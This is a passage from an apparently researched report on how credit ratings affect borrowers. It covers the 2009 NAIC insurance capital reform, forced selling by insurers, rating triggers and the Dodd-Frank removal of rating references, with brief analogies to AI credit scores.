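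*Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* disputes what the reaction means. Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002, and for most bonds the change followed a published formula, so investors could have worked out the new grades before Moody's announced them. If they responded only when the label changed, they were responding to a label that contained no new information about the borrower. This would make the information channel more dangerous than its name suggests, because a grade could move money without informing anyone. The developer of a widely used AI score could have the same effect by rescaling it, even if the model's assessment of every borrower stayed the same.

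Capital rules may also have produced some of the effect. Banks and insurers own municipal bonds too, and a higher rating lowers the capital they must hold. Adelino and colleagues report that a 2014 version of the Cornaggia study attributed the lower yields partly to lower costs of complying with such rules. The 2018 version concludes that ratings matter "apart from any regulatory implications", and Houben describes the evidence for regulation-driven demand as limited.

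### New consequences for unchanged grades

In 2003 the SEC recognised the Dominion Bond Rating Service, a Canadian agency. Investors could already read Dominion's ratings, but recognition made those ratings count under rules that referred to recognised agencies. Some of those rules treat a bond as investment grade only if at least two recognised agencies do, so a favourable rating from Dominion could now qualify a bond that had only one other investment-grade rating. Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found that the average yield of the affected bonds fell by 0.39 percentage points, as reported in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation* (Chen, Lookman and colleagues, 2014). Recognition might also have persuaded some investors that Dominion was a better judge than they had thought, so part of the fall may have come through the information channel.

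Chen and colleagues studied a rule set by a private company, Lehman Brothers, whose bond indexes fund managers used as benchmarks for about $6.1 trillion of investments. Lehman needed its own definition of investment grade for these indexes because the rating agencies often disagree. It had used the lower of the ratings from Moody's and S&P, so a low rating from either agency could exclude a bond. In January 2005 it announced that from July it would use the middle rating of Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

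Lehman's new definition moved 57 bonds in Chen and colleagues' data from junk to investment grade. The agencies had not changed their ratings, and official rules mostly followed the middle rating already, so the bonds' legal treatment did not change either. Compared with similar bonds, their yields were 0.21 percentage points lower by the day of the announcement and 0.64 points lower by July. The usual yield gap between the lowest investment-grade bonds and the highest junk bonds was about half a point, so Lehman's label lowered yields at least as much as a real upgrade across the boundary.

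Trading records fit the explanation that fund managers could now buy bonds their guidelines had excluded. Insurers and investment-grade mutual funds bought unusually heavily, and trading volume temporarily doubled. Funds that track the index cannot have been the only cause, because 23 of the 57 bonds were too small to enter it and gained about as much as the others. Chen and colleagues expected private rules like these to matter more after Congress told regulators to stop using ratings.

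The result rests on one event and a small number of bonds, many of which traded only every other day. The timing was also unusual, because Lehman hurried the change through when investors feared that General Motors and Ford would fall to junk. Chen and colleagues excluded those two companies' bonds, but the turmoil still shows in their results. The initial fall in yields had mostly disappeared a few weeks after the announcement, then returned, three times as large, as the two carmakers slid. The investment-grade label seems to have lowered yields most when investors feared anything labelled junk.

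### Investors who had to sell

Insurers own more than a third of America's investment-grade corporate bonds, and regulators either limit their holdings of junk bonds or require far more capital against them. When a bond is downgraded to junk, many insurers want to sell at once, and there may be too few buyers. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011), in *Regulatory pressure and fire sales in the corporate bond market*, compared insurers that faced the same downgrades but had different amounts of room under the rules. Those with the least room were the most likely to sell.

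An ordinary downgrade brings bad news, so this is not an experiment with an unchanged borrower. In the 2009 version of *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market*, which used transactions from 2001 to 2005, Ellul and colleagues separate the effect of forced selling from that of the news by looking at later prices. The prices of many downgraded bonds hardly moved, but the prices of bonds that insurers were likely to have to sell fell significantly and then recovered. If bad news had caused the fall, there would be little reason for prices to recover. The falls were deeper when insurers as a group were in difficulty and other buyers were short of money.

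*Fallen Angels and Price Pressure*, by Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, looks only at companies whose shares had not reacted significantly to the downgrade, to try to exclude the effect of news about the company. Insurers sold these companies' bonds much faster too, so they were following the rule rather than a new opinion of the company. It is less clear whether their selling reliably moves prices, and Chen and colleagues describe the evidence from the two research teams as mixed.

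The effect of a capital rule tied to ratings can depend on accounting rules that have nothing to do with ratings. Suppose an insurer paid 100 for a mortgage security that now sells for 60, and a downgrade to junk greatly increases the capital it must hold against the security. If its accounts already value the security at 60, selling removes the extra requirement without adding to the recorded loss. If its accounts still value the security at 100, selling would make it record a loss of 40, so the insurer is better off keeping the security and raising capital elsewhere.

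In the United States, property and casualty insurers had to write down securities that became junk, while life insurers could mostly keep them at their original value. Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues (2014), in *Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?*, examined 1,882 insurers between 2004 and 2010, a period that includes the mass downgrades of mortgage securities. Property insurers sold more of the downgraded securities. Life insurers tended to keep them and sell government and corporate bonds that had risen in price since purchase, because selling turned those gains into capital. During the crisis, the bonds on which life insurers had the largest gains did worse than similar bonds. The borrowers that issued these bonds had no connection with the mortgage securities, and no agency had downgraded them.

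Property and life insurers differ in many ways besides accounting, so Ellul and colleagues also compared life insurers in states with stricter and looser accounting rules. Those in the stricter states behaved more like the property insurers, which makes accounting the most likely explanation.

Gomes, Lewis and Nickerson found in *Crowded ratings* that when upgrades and downgrades move unusually many bonds into one rating category, the bonds already there lose value, even though their own ratings have not changed. An inflow of typical size lowers their prices by only about 0.05 percent, but half of the drop remains after five months.

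### Firms downgraded because of their governments

Agencies have traditionally been reluctant to rate a company higher than the government of its country, a policy known as the sovereign ceiling. It is still effectively in force in emerging and developing economies, according to CCSI's *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026), a brief from a research centre at Columbia University. When an agency downgrades a government, it often also downgrades companies that had the same rating, while companies rated slightly lower keep theirs.

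Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, used this policy to compare companies in the same country and year. They matched 73 companies that had been rated at or above their government just before it was downgraded with companies of similar size, debts and cash flow that had been rated below it. If trouble in the country were the whole explanation, it should have hurt the lower-rated companies at least as much, since they were weaker to begin with.

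In the year of the downgrade, the companies at the ceiling cut their investment from 26.6 to 17.7 percent of their capital (their existing productive assets), while the comparison companies cut theirs by 2.6 percentage points. The simple difference between the two groups is 6.4 points, and the main estimate, which corrects for remaining differences between the matched companies, is 8.9. The ceiling therefore reduced these companies' investment by between a quarter and a third. Yields on their bonds also rose more than those of other companies. There is weaker evidence that they borrowed less and sold more shares.

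The effects were stronger for downgrades that raised the capital banks had to hold under Basel II, the international banking rules then in force. This suggests that the effects came through the rules, but Almeida and colleagues advise caution about splitting a sample of only 73 companies. These companies may also have had closer ties to the government than the comparison companies, for instance as its suppliers, though the matching took account of state ownership and exposure to government spending. Governments are mostly downgraded during financial crises, when a company that cannot borrow has trouble raising money any other way. In calmer times the same downgrade might have a much smaller effect.

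Changes in the agencies' rating methods in 2006 had effects in the same direction. Kisgen (2018) found that the companies most affected altered both their financing and their investment, as he had predicted.

### Which channel is stronger

The rule channel has the larger effects on yields. The municipal change lowered yields by 0.10 percentage points for half a step, or perhaps 0.2 for a full step. The figures for Dominion's recognition and Lehman's new label are 0.39 and 0.64. But most city ratings are far above the investment-grade boundary, while all of Lehman's relabelled bonds crossed it. A fair comparison would need an uninformative label change at the boundary among investors not bound by any rule or guideline, and none of these studies includes one.

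The effects also differ in how long they last. Forced selling by insurers pushed prices down until other buyers stepped in. Lehman's relabelled bonds kept their gains through the end of 2005, because the new label had permanently widened the group of investors who could buy them. A temporary fall in price hurts a borrower mainly if it must raise money before the price recovers, as a company that depends on short-term debt often must.

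### Whether a wrong rating could come true

These studies show that ratings have effects, but they provide much less evidence on whether those effects are large enough to make a wrong rating come true. The invented firm that owes 60 with a high rating would deserve a low one only if it owed 70 or more. The largest yield effect in these studies, 0.64 percentage points, would add about 0.4 to its debt and raise its chance of default from 10 to 10.4 percent. Effects of that size could make a low rating come true only for a firm whose chance of default was already within half a percentage point of the level that justifies one.

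Almeida and colleagues come closest to the stronger claim, since the downgrades changed what the companies did as well as what investors would pay for their bonds. But a company that invests a third less may become either more or less likely to default. It loses future earnings, but it keeps cash, and if it borrows less it has less to repay. Almeida and colleagues cite earlier work by Kisgen showing that companies tend to reduce their debts after a downgrade, which would help to prove the lower rating wrong.

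The municipal study has the same ambiguity in the opposite direction. Higher wages and more jobs should give an upgraded county more tax revenue, which supports the better grade, but the county also owes more. Adelino and colleagues did not measure defaults, and the old and new ratings were on different scales, so it is hard to say which grade was wrong. Kliger and Sarig found that new grades left the total value of companies unchanged, which weighs against any large effect of this sort where no contract or rule is involved.

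None of these studies therefore shows a wrong rating becoming true. They mostly measure the price of credit for borrowers who could still get it, so they provide the least evidence about the most dangerous case, the sudden demands for cash that PG&E and AIG faced.

Researchers could use the sovereign ceiling to test whether rating triggers, the clauses that make loans due on a downgrade, cause defaults. They could take companies that were downgraded only because their governments were, and compare those with triggers to those without. If the companies with triggers defaulted much more often, the triggers would be the likely cause. The test would need far more than 73 companies, since few companies default in any year, and a complete record of each company's triggers.

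## The 2009 insurance reform that took ratings out of capital rules

In 2009 American insurance regulators stopped using credit ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities. They kept using ratings for corporate bonds, municipal bonds and most other investments. Economists could therefore compare how the same insurers responded to downgrades that affected their capital requirements and to downgrades that did not.

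Each American state regulates its own insurers, and the state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Since 1994 the NAIC has required insurers to hold capital against each bond, set as a percentage of the bond's book value (its value in the insurer's accounts). Under the old rule, a bond's rating put it in one of six classes, and the class determined the percentage. A life insurer needed 40 cents of capital for a $100 bond rated A or better, $4.60 for one rated BB and $23 for one rated CCC.

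Then the rating agencies downgraded mortgage securities in huge numbers. At the end of 2008, 91 percent of insurers' residential mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee were in the two safest classes, according to the NAIC's *Modeling of U.S. Insurance Industry’s Holdings in Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities*. By mid-2009 only 52 percent were, and the share in the two riskiest classes had risen from 2 to 32 percent.

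Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, calculate that the old rule would have made insurers hold four times as much capital against mortgage securities in 2009 as in 2008. For life insurers alone, the requirement would have risen from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion (NAIC, 2024). Insurers were already losing money and had trouble raising capital. Many would have had to sell the securities, as they did with downgraded corporate bonds. Rating agencies also consider an insurer's capital when they rate the insurer, so downgrades of mortgage securities could have led to downgrades of the insurers that owned them, which use their own ratings to attract customers.

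A life insurers' trade group complained that ratings did not distinguish securities facing a total loss from those facing a small one (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). In a memo that Becker and colleagues reprint, the regulators gave the same reason for the reform and also questioned the accuracy of ratings. Representatives of the rating agencies told a public hearing that insurance regulators should not rely on ratings for regulatory purposes.

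### Loss estimates instead of ratings

The regulators hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each residential mortgage security, starting at the end of 2009. A year later its rival BlackRock began doing the same for commercial mortgage securities, which are backed by loans on offices, shops and other business property. PIMCO estimated how much principal each security would lose in each of five economic scenarios, then averaged the results, weighting likelier scenarios more heavily. The regulators chose the scenarios after public comment.

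The new charge depends on the estimated loss minus the discount, which is how far the insurer's book value is below face value. Suppose PIMCO estimates that a security with a face value of $100 will lose 12 percent, and an insurer carries it at $90. The discount is 10 percent, so the insurer needs about $2 of capital to cover the 2 percent it has not yet recorded as a loss.

The exact charge still comes from the six classes. The table shows how each rule assigns these classes for a life insurer. Unrecorded loss is the book value minus the security's estimated value, as a percentage of book value.

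| Class | Rating under the old rule | Unrecorded loss under the new rule | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or better | Below 0.85% | 0.4% |
| 2 | BBB | 0.85% to 2.95% | 1.3% |
| 3 | BB | 2.95% to 7.3% | 4.6% |
| 4 | B | 7.3% to 16.5% | 10% |
| 5 | CCC | 16.5% to 26.5% | 23% |
| 6 | Below CCC | 26.5% or more | 30% |

In the example, the unrecorded loss is $2 on a book value of $90, or 2.2 percent. That puts the security in class 2, so the insurer needs $1.17 in capital. If the security was rated CCC, the old rule would have required $20.70.

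Subtracting the discount makes sense because an insurer that has written a security down has already taken the loss out of its own funds. The NAIC's staff gave the example of securities that ratings would have put in class 6 at the end of 2011. Insurers carried them at 54 percent of face value on average, and their expected recovery under the model was 59 percent. A 30 percent charge on top of the write-down would have counted much of the same loss twice.

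But the subtraction also brought most charges close to zero. Accounting rules made insurers write most of their mortgage securities down to the market price, which averaged 81 percent of face value. PIMCO's and BlackRock's estimates averaged 86 percent, partly because they left out lost interest payments. A typical security that had been written down therefore had a book value below the estimate and fell into class 1.

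### What insurers did after the reform

Becker and colleagues followed insurers' bond holdings and sales from 2005 to 2015. Junk made up an average of 2.6 percent of insurers' mortgage securities from 2005 to 2008. Downgrades raised that share to 22 percent in 2009, and it reached 34 percent by 2015. The junk share of their other bonds stayed at almost exactly 5 percent over the whole period, because insurers sold downgraded bonds and bought highly rated ones. In 2015, mortgage securities were about 8 percent of insurers' bond holdings but 40 percent of their junk bonds.

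These totals alone do not show that the capital rule made the difference. No other large class of bonds was downgraded on this scale, and insurers may have kept mortgage securities because hardly anyone would buy them. Becker and colleagues therefore also compared downgrades that would have moved a security into a class requiring more capital under the old rule with downgrades that would not. Before the reform, moving from class 2 to class 3 made an insurer about 2.2 percentage points more likely to sell a mortgage security within the year. After the reform, that extra selling almost disappeared for mortgage securities, but it continued for other bonds, whose capital requirements still depended on ratings.

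Insurers still cared about capital after the reform. Two insurers can carry the same security at different values, so the same estimate can put it on opposite sides of a cutoff for each of them. When the new score moved a security into a class with a higher capital requirement, life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell it, depending on the class. Property insurers reacted at only one of the five cutoffs. Becker and colleagues suggest that this is partly because property insurers' capital needs depend more on the risks of the policies they write than on their investments.

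The reform therefore removed ratings from the rule, but a capital charge still followed automatically from someone's assessment. Life insurers still sold assets when the charge rose.

Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, also found that insurers became less likely to sell both distressed mortgage securities and corporate bonds that had risen in price. The relief on mortgage securities therefore reduced the selling that had hurt unrelated borrowers during the crisis. Insurers raised less capital from outside investors as well.

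### One assessor for each kind of security

After the reform, one firm's estimate determined a mortgage security's class for all insurers, whereas several agencies' ratings could determine it before. In 2015 BlackRock replaced PIMCO and became the only assessor for both residential and commercial securities (Abramov, Adelson and colleagues, 2016, *Private-Label Mortgage Securitization Market Challenges and the Implications for Insurers*). The two firms had used the same commercial software to calculate how each security divides losses among its holders, so even if both had assessed a security, their estimates would have shared a source of error.

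In the earlier example of ten lenders, relying on a single source made a self-fulfilling mistake nearly eight times as likely. Yet forced selling fell after insurers moved to a single source. Better assessments cannot explain this, because Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found that the new estimates predicted defaults no better than ratings did. They also found no evidence that PIMCO or BlackRock had used its new position to benefit its own trading.

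After the reform, insurers needed much less capital when a security received a bad assessment, and the amount depended on the value at which each insurer carried it. Suppose PIMCO estimates a 12 percent loss on a $100 security that one life insurer carries at $100 and another at $85. The first needs $10 of capital and the second 34 cents. Under the old rule, a CCC rating would have put both holdings in class 5 on the same day, giving both insurers a reason to sell.

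The estimates did fall for all insurers at once over the next two years. For the 15,627 residential securities that PIMCO assessed each year, the average expected recovery fell from 85 percent of face value at the end of 2009 to 79 percent at the end of 2011. Insurers did not rush to sell. Their holdings shrank modestly in 2011, which the NAIC's staff attributed mainly to repayments, write-downs and a shortage of new securities to buy.

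This protection came from the low book values left by the crash. An insurer that buys a new security at full price has no discount to subtract. If house prices fell sharply, the estimates would drop for every insurer in the same year, and those that had paid full price would move together into classes with higher capital requirements. The scenarios could make the drop larger, because half of the weight goes to an economic forecaster's best guess for that year. Abramov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the process pro-cyclical, meaning that it exaggerates booms and slumps. Most rating agencies, by contrast, try to look past the economic cycle.

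### The new input or the lower charge

The reform both changed who assessed the securities and greatly reduced the capital charge, so the fall in selling cannot be credited to the removal of ratings alone. Figures from Abramov and colleagues help separate the two effects. At the end of 2015, ratings would have put 19.7 percent of insurers' residential mortgage securities in class 1. Loss estimates without the discount would have put 46 percent there, and the actual rule, which subtracts the discount, put 93.9 percent there. By this count, replacing ratings accounted for about a third of the shift and the discount for about two-thirds.

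The split is rough because it counts securities rather than dollars of capital, and it would differ if the discount were added first. But regulators could have subtracted the discount and still kept ratings. They did this for about 300 residential securities that the model did not cover, by combining the old ratings with each insurer's book value.

For commercial mortgage securities, the reform came closer to changing only the assessor. The capital requirement for them rose in 2010, the first year of BlackRock's estimates, according to the NAIC's *Modeling of US Insurance Industry’s Holdings in Non-Agency Mortgage-Backed Securities*. Even in 2012, 89 percent of insurers' holdings were in the same class as ratings would have given them. Evidence that insurers stopped selling these securities after downgrades as readily as they stopped selling residential ones would suggest that replacing ratings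 matters in itself, but Becker and colleagues and Hanley and Nikolova both analysed sales of the two kinds together.

The same distinction applies to AI scores. A bank that replaces one widely used model with another, but still automatically refuses anyone with a low score, has changed only the input. The insurance evidence suggests that lowering the penalty for a bad score, or making it depend on what the bank already knows about the borrower, would do more good.

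### Whether the reform prevented a fire sale

By the end of 2010, the reform had reduced insurers' capital requirements by more than $18 billion, according to Becker and colleagues. Hanley and Nikolova estimate $17.6 billion, as Ellul reports in *Paper Spotlight*. Without this relief, insurers would have had to raise capital when investors were least willing to provide it, or sell assets in a market with few buyers. From 2008 to 2011 they wrote down their residential mortgage securities by almost $30 billion, half of it in 2009 (NAIC, 2012), and selling at crisis prices would have added to their losses.

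Insurers that waited did well, as the market value of their residential mortgage securities rose from 75 percent of face value at the end of 2011 to 82 percent a year later, above the average book value. Becker and Opp accept that regulators may have wanted to avoid a fire sale, but they doubt that the recovery proves the regulators right, since it may have been luck. Nobody can observe what prices would have been under the old rule.

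There is also some doubt about how many insurers would have had to sell. Regulators intervene only when an insurer's capital falls below twice the requirement, and most insurers hold far more than that. In *Liquidity, Capital Constraints, and Rating Migration in Structured Fixed Income*, Buschbom and Eastman (2016) studied 781 insurers that owned commercial mortgage securities when an agency downgraded them. They conclude that regulatory capital was not the main reason for selling. Insurers with riskier portfolios were less likely to sell, probably because selling at a loss would have reduced their capital further.

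The study's data run from 2006 to 2013, and most of the downgrades came between 2009 and 2012. By the time of the later ones, BlackRock's estimates had replaced ratings, so a downgrade no longer raised the capital charge, and capital requirements probably did not drive those sales. The study is better evidence that insurers avoid recording losses than that the old rule was harmless.

Even if the reform prevented a fire sale, it went further than necessary, because temporary relief on the securities insurers already owned would have been enough. HousingWire reported that PIMCO's classes were originally meant to apply only to year-end 2009 accounts, but the regulators kept the new method and applied it to new purchases as well.

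### Whether it left insurers with too little capital

Capital is supposed to absorb unexpected losses, but the new charge covers only the expected loss that an insurer has not yet recorded. Becker and Opp give the example of a $100 security with a 5 percent chance of paying nothing. The security is worth about $95, and an insurer that carries it at that value needs almost no capital, although the insurer could lose the whole $95.

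The rule misses this risk because it uses only the average of the scenarios. In 2015 the harshest scenario, in which house prices fell 43 percent, had a weight of 15 percent. Suppose one security would lose 12 percent of its face value in every scenario, and another would lose 80 percent in the harshest one and nothing in the others. Both have an estimated loss of 12 percent. A life insurer that carries each at $88 per $100 of face value needs only 35 cents of capital for either, but in the harshest scenario it would lose $68 on the second and nothing on the first. The NAIC's staff knew that insurers held some securities like the second, which they called "cuspy" bonds. In a 2012 NAIC report, they described the residential bonds with substantial downside risk as a relatively small share of the total.

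Many such securities fail in the same slump, so owning a large number of them does not protect an insurer. Insurers that rely on the same model may also buy the same securities, because the model makes those securities look safe to all of them.

Insurers bought riskier securities once the capital charge fell. Becker and Opp found that investment-grade securities made up 92.5 percent, by value, of the newly issued commercial mortgage securities insurers bought in the two years before the reform, but only 47 percent in the two years after. The share for new corporate bonds, which still depended on ratings, fell only from 91.3 to 89.1 percent. Insurers with little spare capital changed their trading most. Hanley and Nikolova also found that insurers, especially those that had saved the most capital under the new rule, bought more low-rated mortgage securities.

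Becker and colleagues estimate that insurers' share of new junk mortgage securities rose by about 4.6 percentage points relative to their share of other new mortgage securities, and that life insurers accounted for all of the rise. They add that these purchases contributed only modestly to the industry's overall risk, because few new mortgage securities were available to buy. Most of the junk that insurers held in 2015 was old securities they had kept.

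By 2012, insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital against mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion if ratings had still applied, according to Becker and Opp. The difference overstates how much capital the reform removed, because the second figure assumes that insurers would have kept the same securities under the old rule, and they would probably have sold some of the worst. But it shows how much more risk insurers could now take with the same capital. The beneficiaries were mostly large insurers, and a disproportionate share were life insurers. This is consistent with the suspicion that the industry influenced the reform, but equally consistent with regulators trying to rescue the companies that owned the most mortgage securities.

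Regulators could still tighten the rule by changing the scenarios, a kind of control they had never had over the agencies' ratings. In November 2012 their task force voted 11 to 2 for assumptions that required more capital, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *NAIC Approves New Valuation Model for RMBS, CMBS Requiring Higher Capital Requirements* (2012). The asset manager AAM reports that the classes remain more lenient than ratings would be. House prices rose from 2011 until 2015, when Becker and colleagues' data end, so those years include no slump to test whether the remaining capital was enough.

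## Other ways of weakening the link between a rating and an action

In 2009 American insurance regulators reduced forced selling mainly by cutting the extra capital an insurer needed after a bad assessment. Borrowers, rating agencies, legislators and central banks have tried other measures since Enron collapsed in 2001. Some changed the contracts and rules that turn a downgrade into an action, and others changed how agencies decide on downgrades. Few economists have tested whether these measures made downgrades less harmful, so the evidence often comes from a few companies' experience or from studies of other questions.

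### Taking triggers out of contracts

In early 2002 S&P asked 1,000 investment-grade companies in the United States and Europe what could suddenly drain their cash. Electric Utility Week's *S&P Sees Eight Power Firms at Risk of Liquidity Crisis If Downgraded* (2002) reports that about 90 percent replied and about 500 had at least one such exposure. But S&P put only 24 on what it called a credit cliff, where a modest decline in a company's finances could leave it short of cash. Moody's surveyed companies the same year and found rating triggers at seven out of eight. S&P's much smaller count suggests that most triggers were not dangerous on their own, and that companies could remove much of the danger by rewriting a few contracts.

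The energy company Williams, one of the 24, reported that at the end of 2001 a downgrade could have forced it to repay $816 million early. Three months later, that figure was down to $182 million. In one deal, Williams exchanged a possible sudden payment for a definite one by agreeing to buy out investors' $560 million stake over the next year. Its trading partners could still demand up to $500 million in collateral if its rating fell to junk.

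Moody's reported in July 2002 that Dynegy and El Paso, another energy company, had also refinanced debts to remove dangerous triggers. S&P soon cut both Dynegy and Williams to junk, according to GlobalCapital's *S&P Slices Energy Companies To Junk*. Enron had filed for bankruptcy four days after losing its investment grade. In early 2003, however, Williams was selling assets and expected to meet its debts, and El Paso had just obtained a $1.2 billion loan, according to *Credit watch*, a market report on Risk.net. These companies may have survived because they removed the triggers, or because they had more to sell than Enron and had not hidden billions of dollars in debt.

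A downgrade can still put a company under pressure when the worst triggers are gone, as happened to Reliant Resources, another company on S&P's list. None of its loans fell due because of a downgrade. But on 31 July 2002 Moody's cut its rating by three steps, from Baa3 to Ba3, which let trading partners demand roughly $500 million in extra collateral. The Houston Chronicle reported that S&P then lowered its own rating by one step, citing Moody's downgrade and the collateral demands. This was a short downgrade spiral, in which one agency's decision gave the other a good reason to follow. Reliant had about $1.2 billion in cash and unused credit, enough to meet the demands. But it also had $4.2 billion of bank loans to renew by the following February, and its lenders could refuse to renew them even without a trigger.

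Removing triggers is hardest for the companies that need it most, because lenders have little reason to give up protection when a borrower is getting weaker. Northern Border Partners, the pipeline company with two conflicting clauses, decided it could not afford to renegotiate. AT&T planned to separate its cable television business from its telephone business, but afterwards it could use its $8 billion credit line only if it was rated Baa1 or better. Moody's already rated AT&T Baa2, so the company had to bargain with its banks before going ahead.

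Some contracts instead made the trigger harder to set off by adding a second condition. In one of Dominion Resources' financing deals, investors could be repaid early only if the company's rating fell to the lowest investment grade and its share price also stayed below $45.97 for ten trading days. The shares were trading at $61.64 in May 2002. A share-price condition protects a company from a downgrade that shareholders think is mistaken, but it protects less well if the downgrade itself pushes the shares down, or if the agency and the shareholders are reacting to the same false report. Similarly, a bank whose software cuts off credit when an AI model's score falls could also require something the model does not decide, such as a missed payment.

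Lenders can also tie interest to a borrower's accounts rather than its rating, for example to the ratio of its debt to its cash flow. Herpfer and Maturana estimate that loans whose interest depends on the borrower's financial health total over $2 trillion, and that less than half of this amount depends only on ratings. Tying interest to accounts removes the shared judgment, but some of the feedback remains, because a company with falling cash flow pays more interest, which leaves it with even less cash.

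Lenders seem to have moved away from ratings after the financial crisis without being ordered to. In *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, deHaan (2016) found that ratings ranked corporate borrowers by risk more accurately after the crisis than before it, yet fewer loans tied their interest rates to ratings.

### Telling investors about triggers

In January 2002 the SEC told companies to consider disclosing any rating trigger, meaning a clause under which a lower credit rating could force early payment or extra collateral. Its *Commission Statement About Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* created no new legal requirement, but reminded companies that existing rules covered events that were "reasonably likely", even if they were less likely than not. Some companies told Moody's that they would disclose more in future. Others had found old triggers they did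 not know about and had set up controls on signing new ones.

Disclosing rating triggers lets investors demand a higher return from a company with dangerous ones, which encourages the company to avoid them. But disclosure may also speed up a run, because a lender who knows that a downgrade will entitle others to billions in collateral has a reason to leave first. AIG disclosed its triggers a month before they took effect, and nobody knows whether this made lenders leave sooner.

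### Agencies that hesitate to downgrade

When Moody's began its survival tests in 2002, it counted a company's refusal to list its triggers against the company. No study shows whether the tests led companies to remove triggers, but two studies cast doubt on Moody's promise that triggers would not hold back a downgrade.

Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, examined the adjustments Moody's makes to companies' accounts for off-balance-sheet debt and for factors that are hard to measure. Moody's made more favourable adjustments for borrowers whose loan interest depended on their rating, including borrowers hit by an economic shock. These adjustments were less favourable when Moody's had more of its reputation at stake.

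Herpfer and Maturana found that Moody's and S&P were each reluctant to make costly downgrades, and that this reluctance hardly changed between 2001 and 2016. They found no improvement after both agencies settled with the US government over their mortgage ratings and renewed their commitment to accurate ratings.

This reluctance weakens the feedback by preventing some downgrades that would have raised a borrower's interest. But it must rarely have saved a company from a self-fulfilling downgrade, because the median downgrade would have cost the borrower $520,000 a year, too little to threaten most companies large enough to have a rating. The reluctance was strongest when the agency's own rating set the interest.

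Lenders bore the cost of the inflated ratings. For each standard deviation of downgrade cost, banks charged a spread over the benchmark rate that was about 6 percent higher, so they partly allowed for the inflation. They were also more likely to sell such loans and sold them faster. A year after the loan began, buyers such as mutual funds demanded much less extra return for the inflated ratings. The developer of a widely used AI credit score could cause the same trouble by making the score slow to fall for borrowers with harsh contracts. Banks that knew about the adjustment could allow for it, but investors who bought their loans might not.

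Rating agencies can also soften the feedback by changing ratings rarely. Moody's explained that investors want stable ratings because triggers and portfolio rules make a rating change costly to reverse, so it tries to respond only to lasting changes in risk. This prevents some sales that investors would regret, but it also delays real warnings, as critics complained in the case of Enron.

### What Congress removed in 2010

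Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, and in it tried to eliminate the link between ratings and actions in federal regulation. Section 939A required federal agencies to find every mention of credit ratings in their rules, remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings", and substitute whatever standard each agency thought appropriate. Soroushian sorts the substitutes into the types in the table.

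| Substitute | Example | Effect of a downgrade | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A bank may hold a bond if it judges that the issuer has "adequate capacity" to pay | None unless the bank changes its mind, though it may still consult ratings if it can justify doing so | Banks gain by judging their own assets to be safe |
| Formula | Capital against packages of loans rises with the share of loans at least 90 days late | None | The formula responds only after borrowers have missed payments |
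| Outside classification | Capital against foreign government debt follows country grades from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | None unless the OECD also changes its grade | The OECD states that its grades do not measure the risk of government default |

The definitions replaced required reliance on ratings with judgment. In 2002 a money market fund could hold only securities with one of the two highest ratings, whereas since 2015 its board has decided whether a security carries "minimal" risk. Boards can disagree about the same security, so a mistaken downgrade should cause fewer funds to sell at the same time. But a board that fears being the only one that is wrong may keep following the ratings.

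Regulators went further with banks' holdings of corporate bonds. Basel II had sorted these bonds into four levels of risk by rating. The American version of its successor, Basel III, has only one level, so a downgrade does not change the capital a bank must hold against a bond. But because banks save no capital by choosing safer bonds, they have an incentive to buy riskier ones with higher yields.

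Mollengarden (2018), in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, argues that section 939A probably made regulation costlier and vaguer without making investors depend less on ratings. Congress was worried about excessive reliance, which implies that some reliance is healthy, yet it banned every reference to ratings. Mollengarden compares this to fighting obesity by making everyone stop eating. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it does not address the worry about feedback, because even a moderate number of investors can cause a fire sale if a rule makes them all sell at the same rating.

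The SEC finished removing references to credit ratings from its rules in June 2023, according to SEC (2023). The last change was to Regulation M, which prohibits trading that could artificially influence the market for newly offered securities and had exempted investment-grade ones. Davis Polk's *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M* counts this as the SEC's third attempt in 15 years. Leong's *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Remove and Replace Credit Ratings References* reports that the new exemption applies to issuers whose chance of default, as estimated by a mathematical model of credit risk, is 0.055 percent or less, about one in 1,800. The SEC replaced one shared assessment with another but kept the automatic consequence. An issuer that crosses the threshold can still lose the exemption overnight, though little harm can follow because only a few trading restrictions depend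 on it.

### Two studies that mostly measure something else

The Dodd-Frank Act also changed the agencies' legal position, and researchers who report the effects of "Dodd-Frank" on ratings are often measuring these changes. Section 933 made it easier for investors to sue, who now had to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. Section 932 required more disclosure and let the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings proved inaccurate. The liability rules took effect at once, but regulators took years to carry out section 939A.

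In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings from before July 2010 with ratings from July 2010 to May 2012. Bank regulators published their first replacement definition a month after the data end, so the study is mainly about liability, which made agencies more afraid of rating a bond too high than too low. The odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the law, with other factors held constant. Bond prices fell by an average of 0.65 percent when a bond was downgraded after the law, compared with 1.02 percent before the law.

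Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that investors had learned to discount downgrades that agencies made to protect themselves. They see this as bad news because ratings had become less informative, but it helps a borrower worried about self-fulfilling downgrades, since a smaller fall in price means a weaker reaction. The odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, also rose to 1.84 times their earlier level. So these harsher ratings did not generally cause the defaults they warned of, at least not quickly. This is only weak evidence that such ratings are not self-fulfilling, because most junk bonds survive any given year and the economy was recovering.

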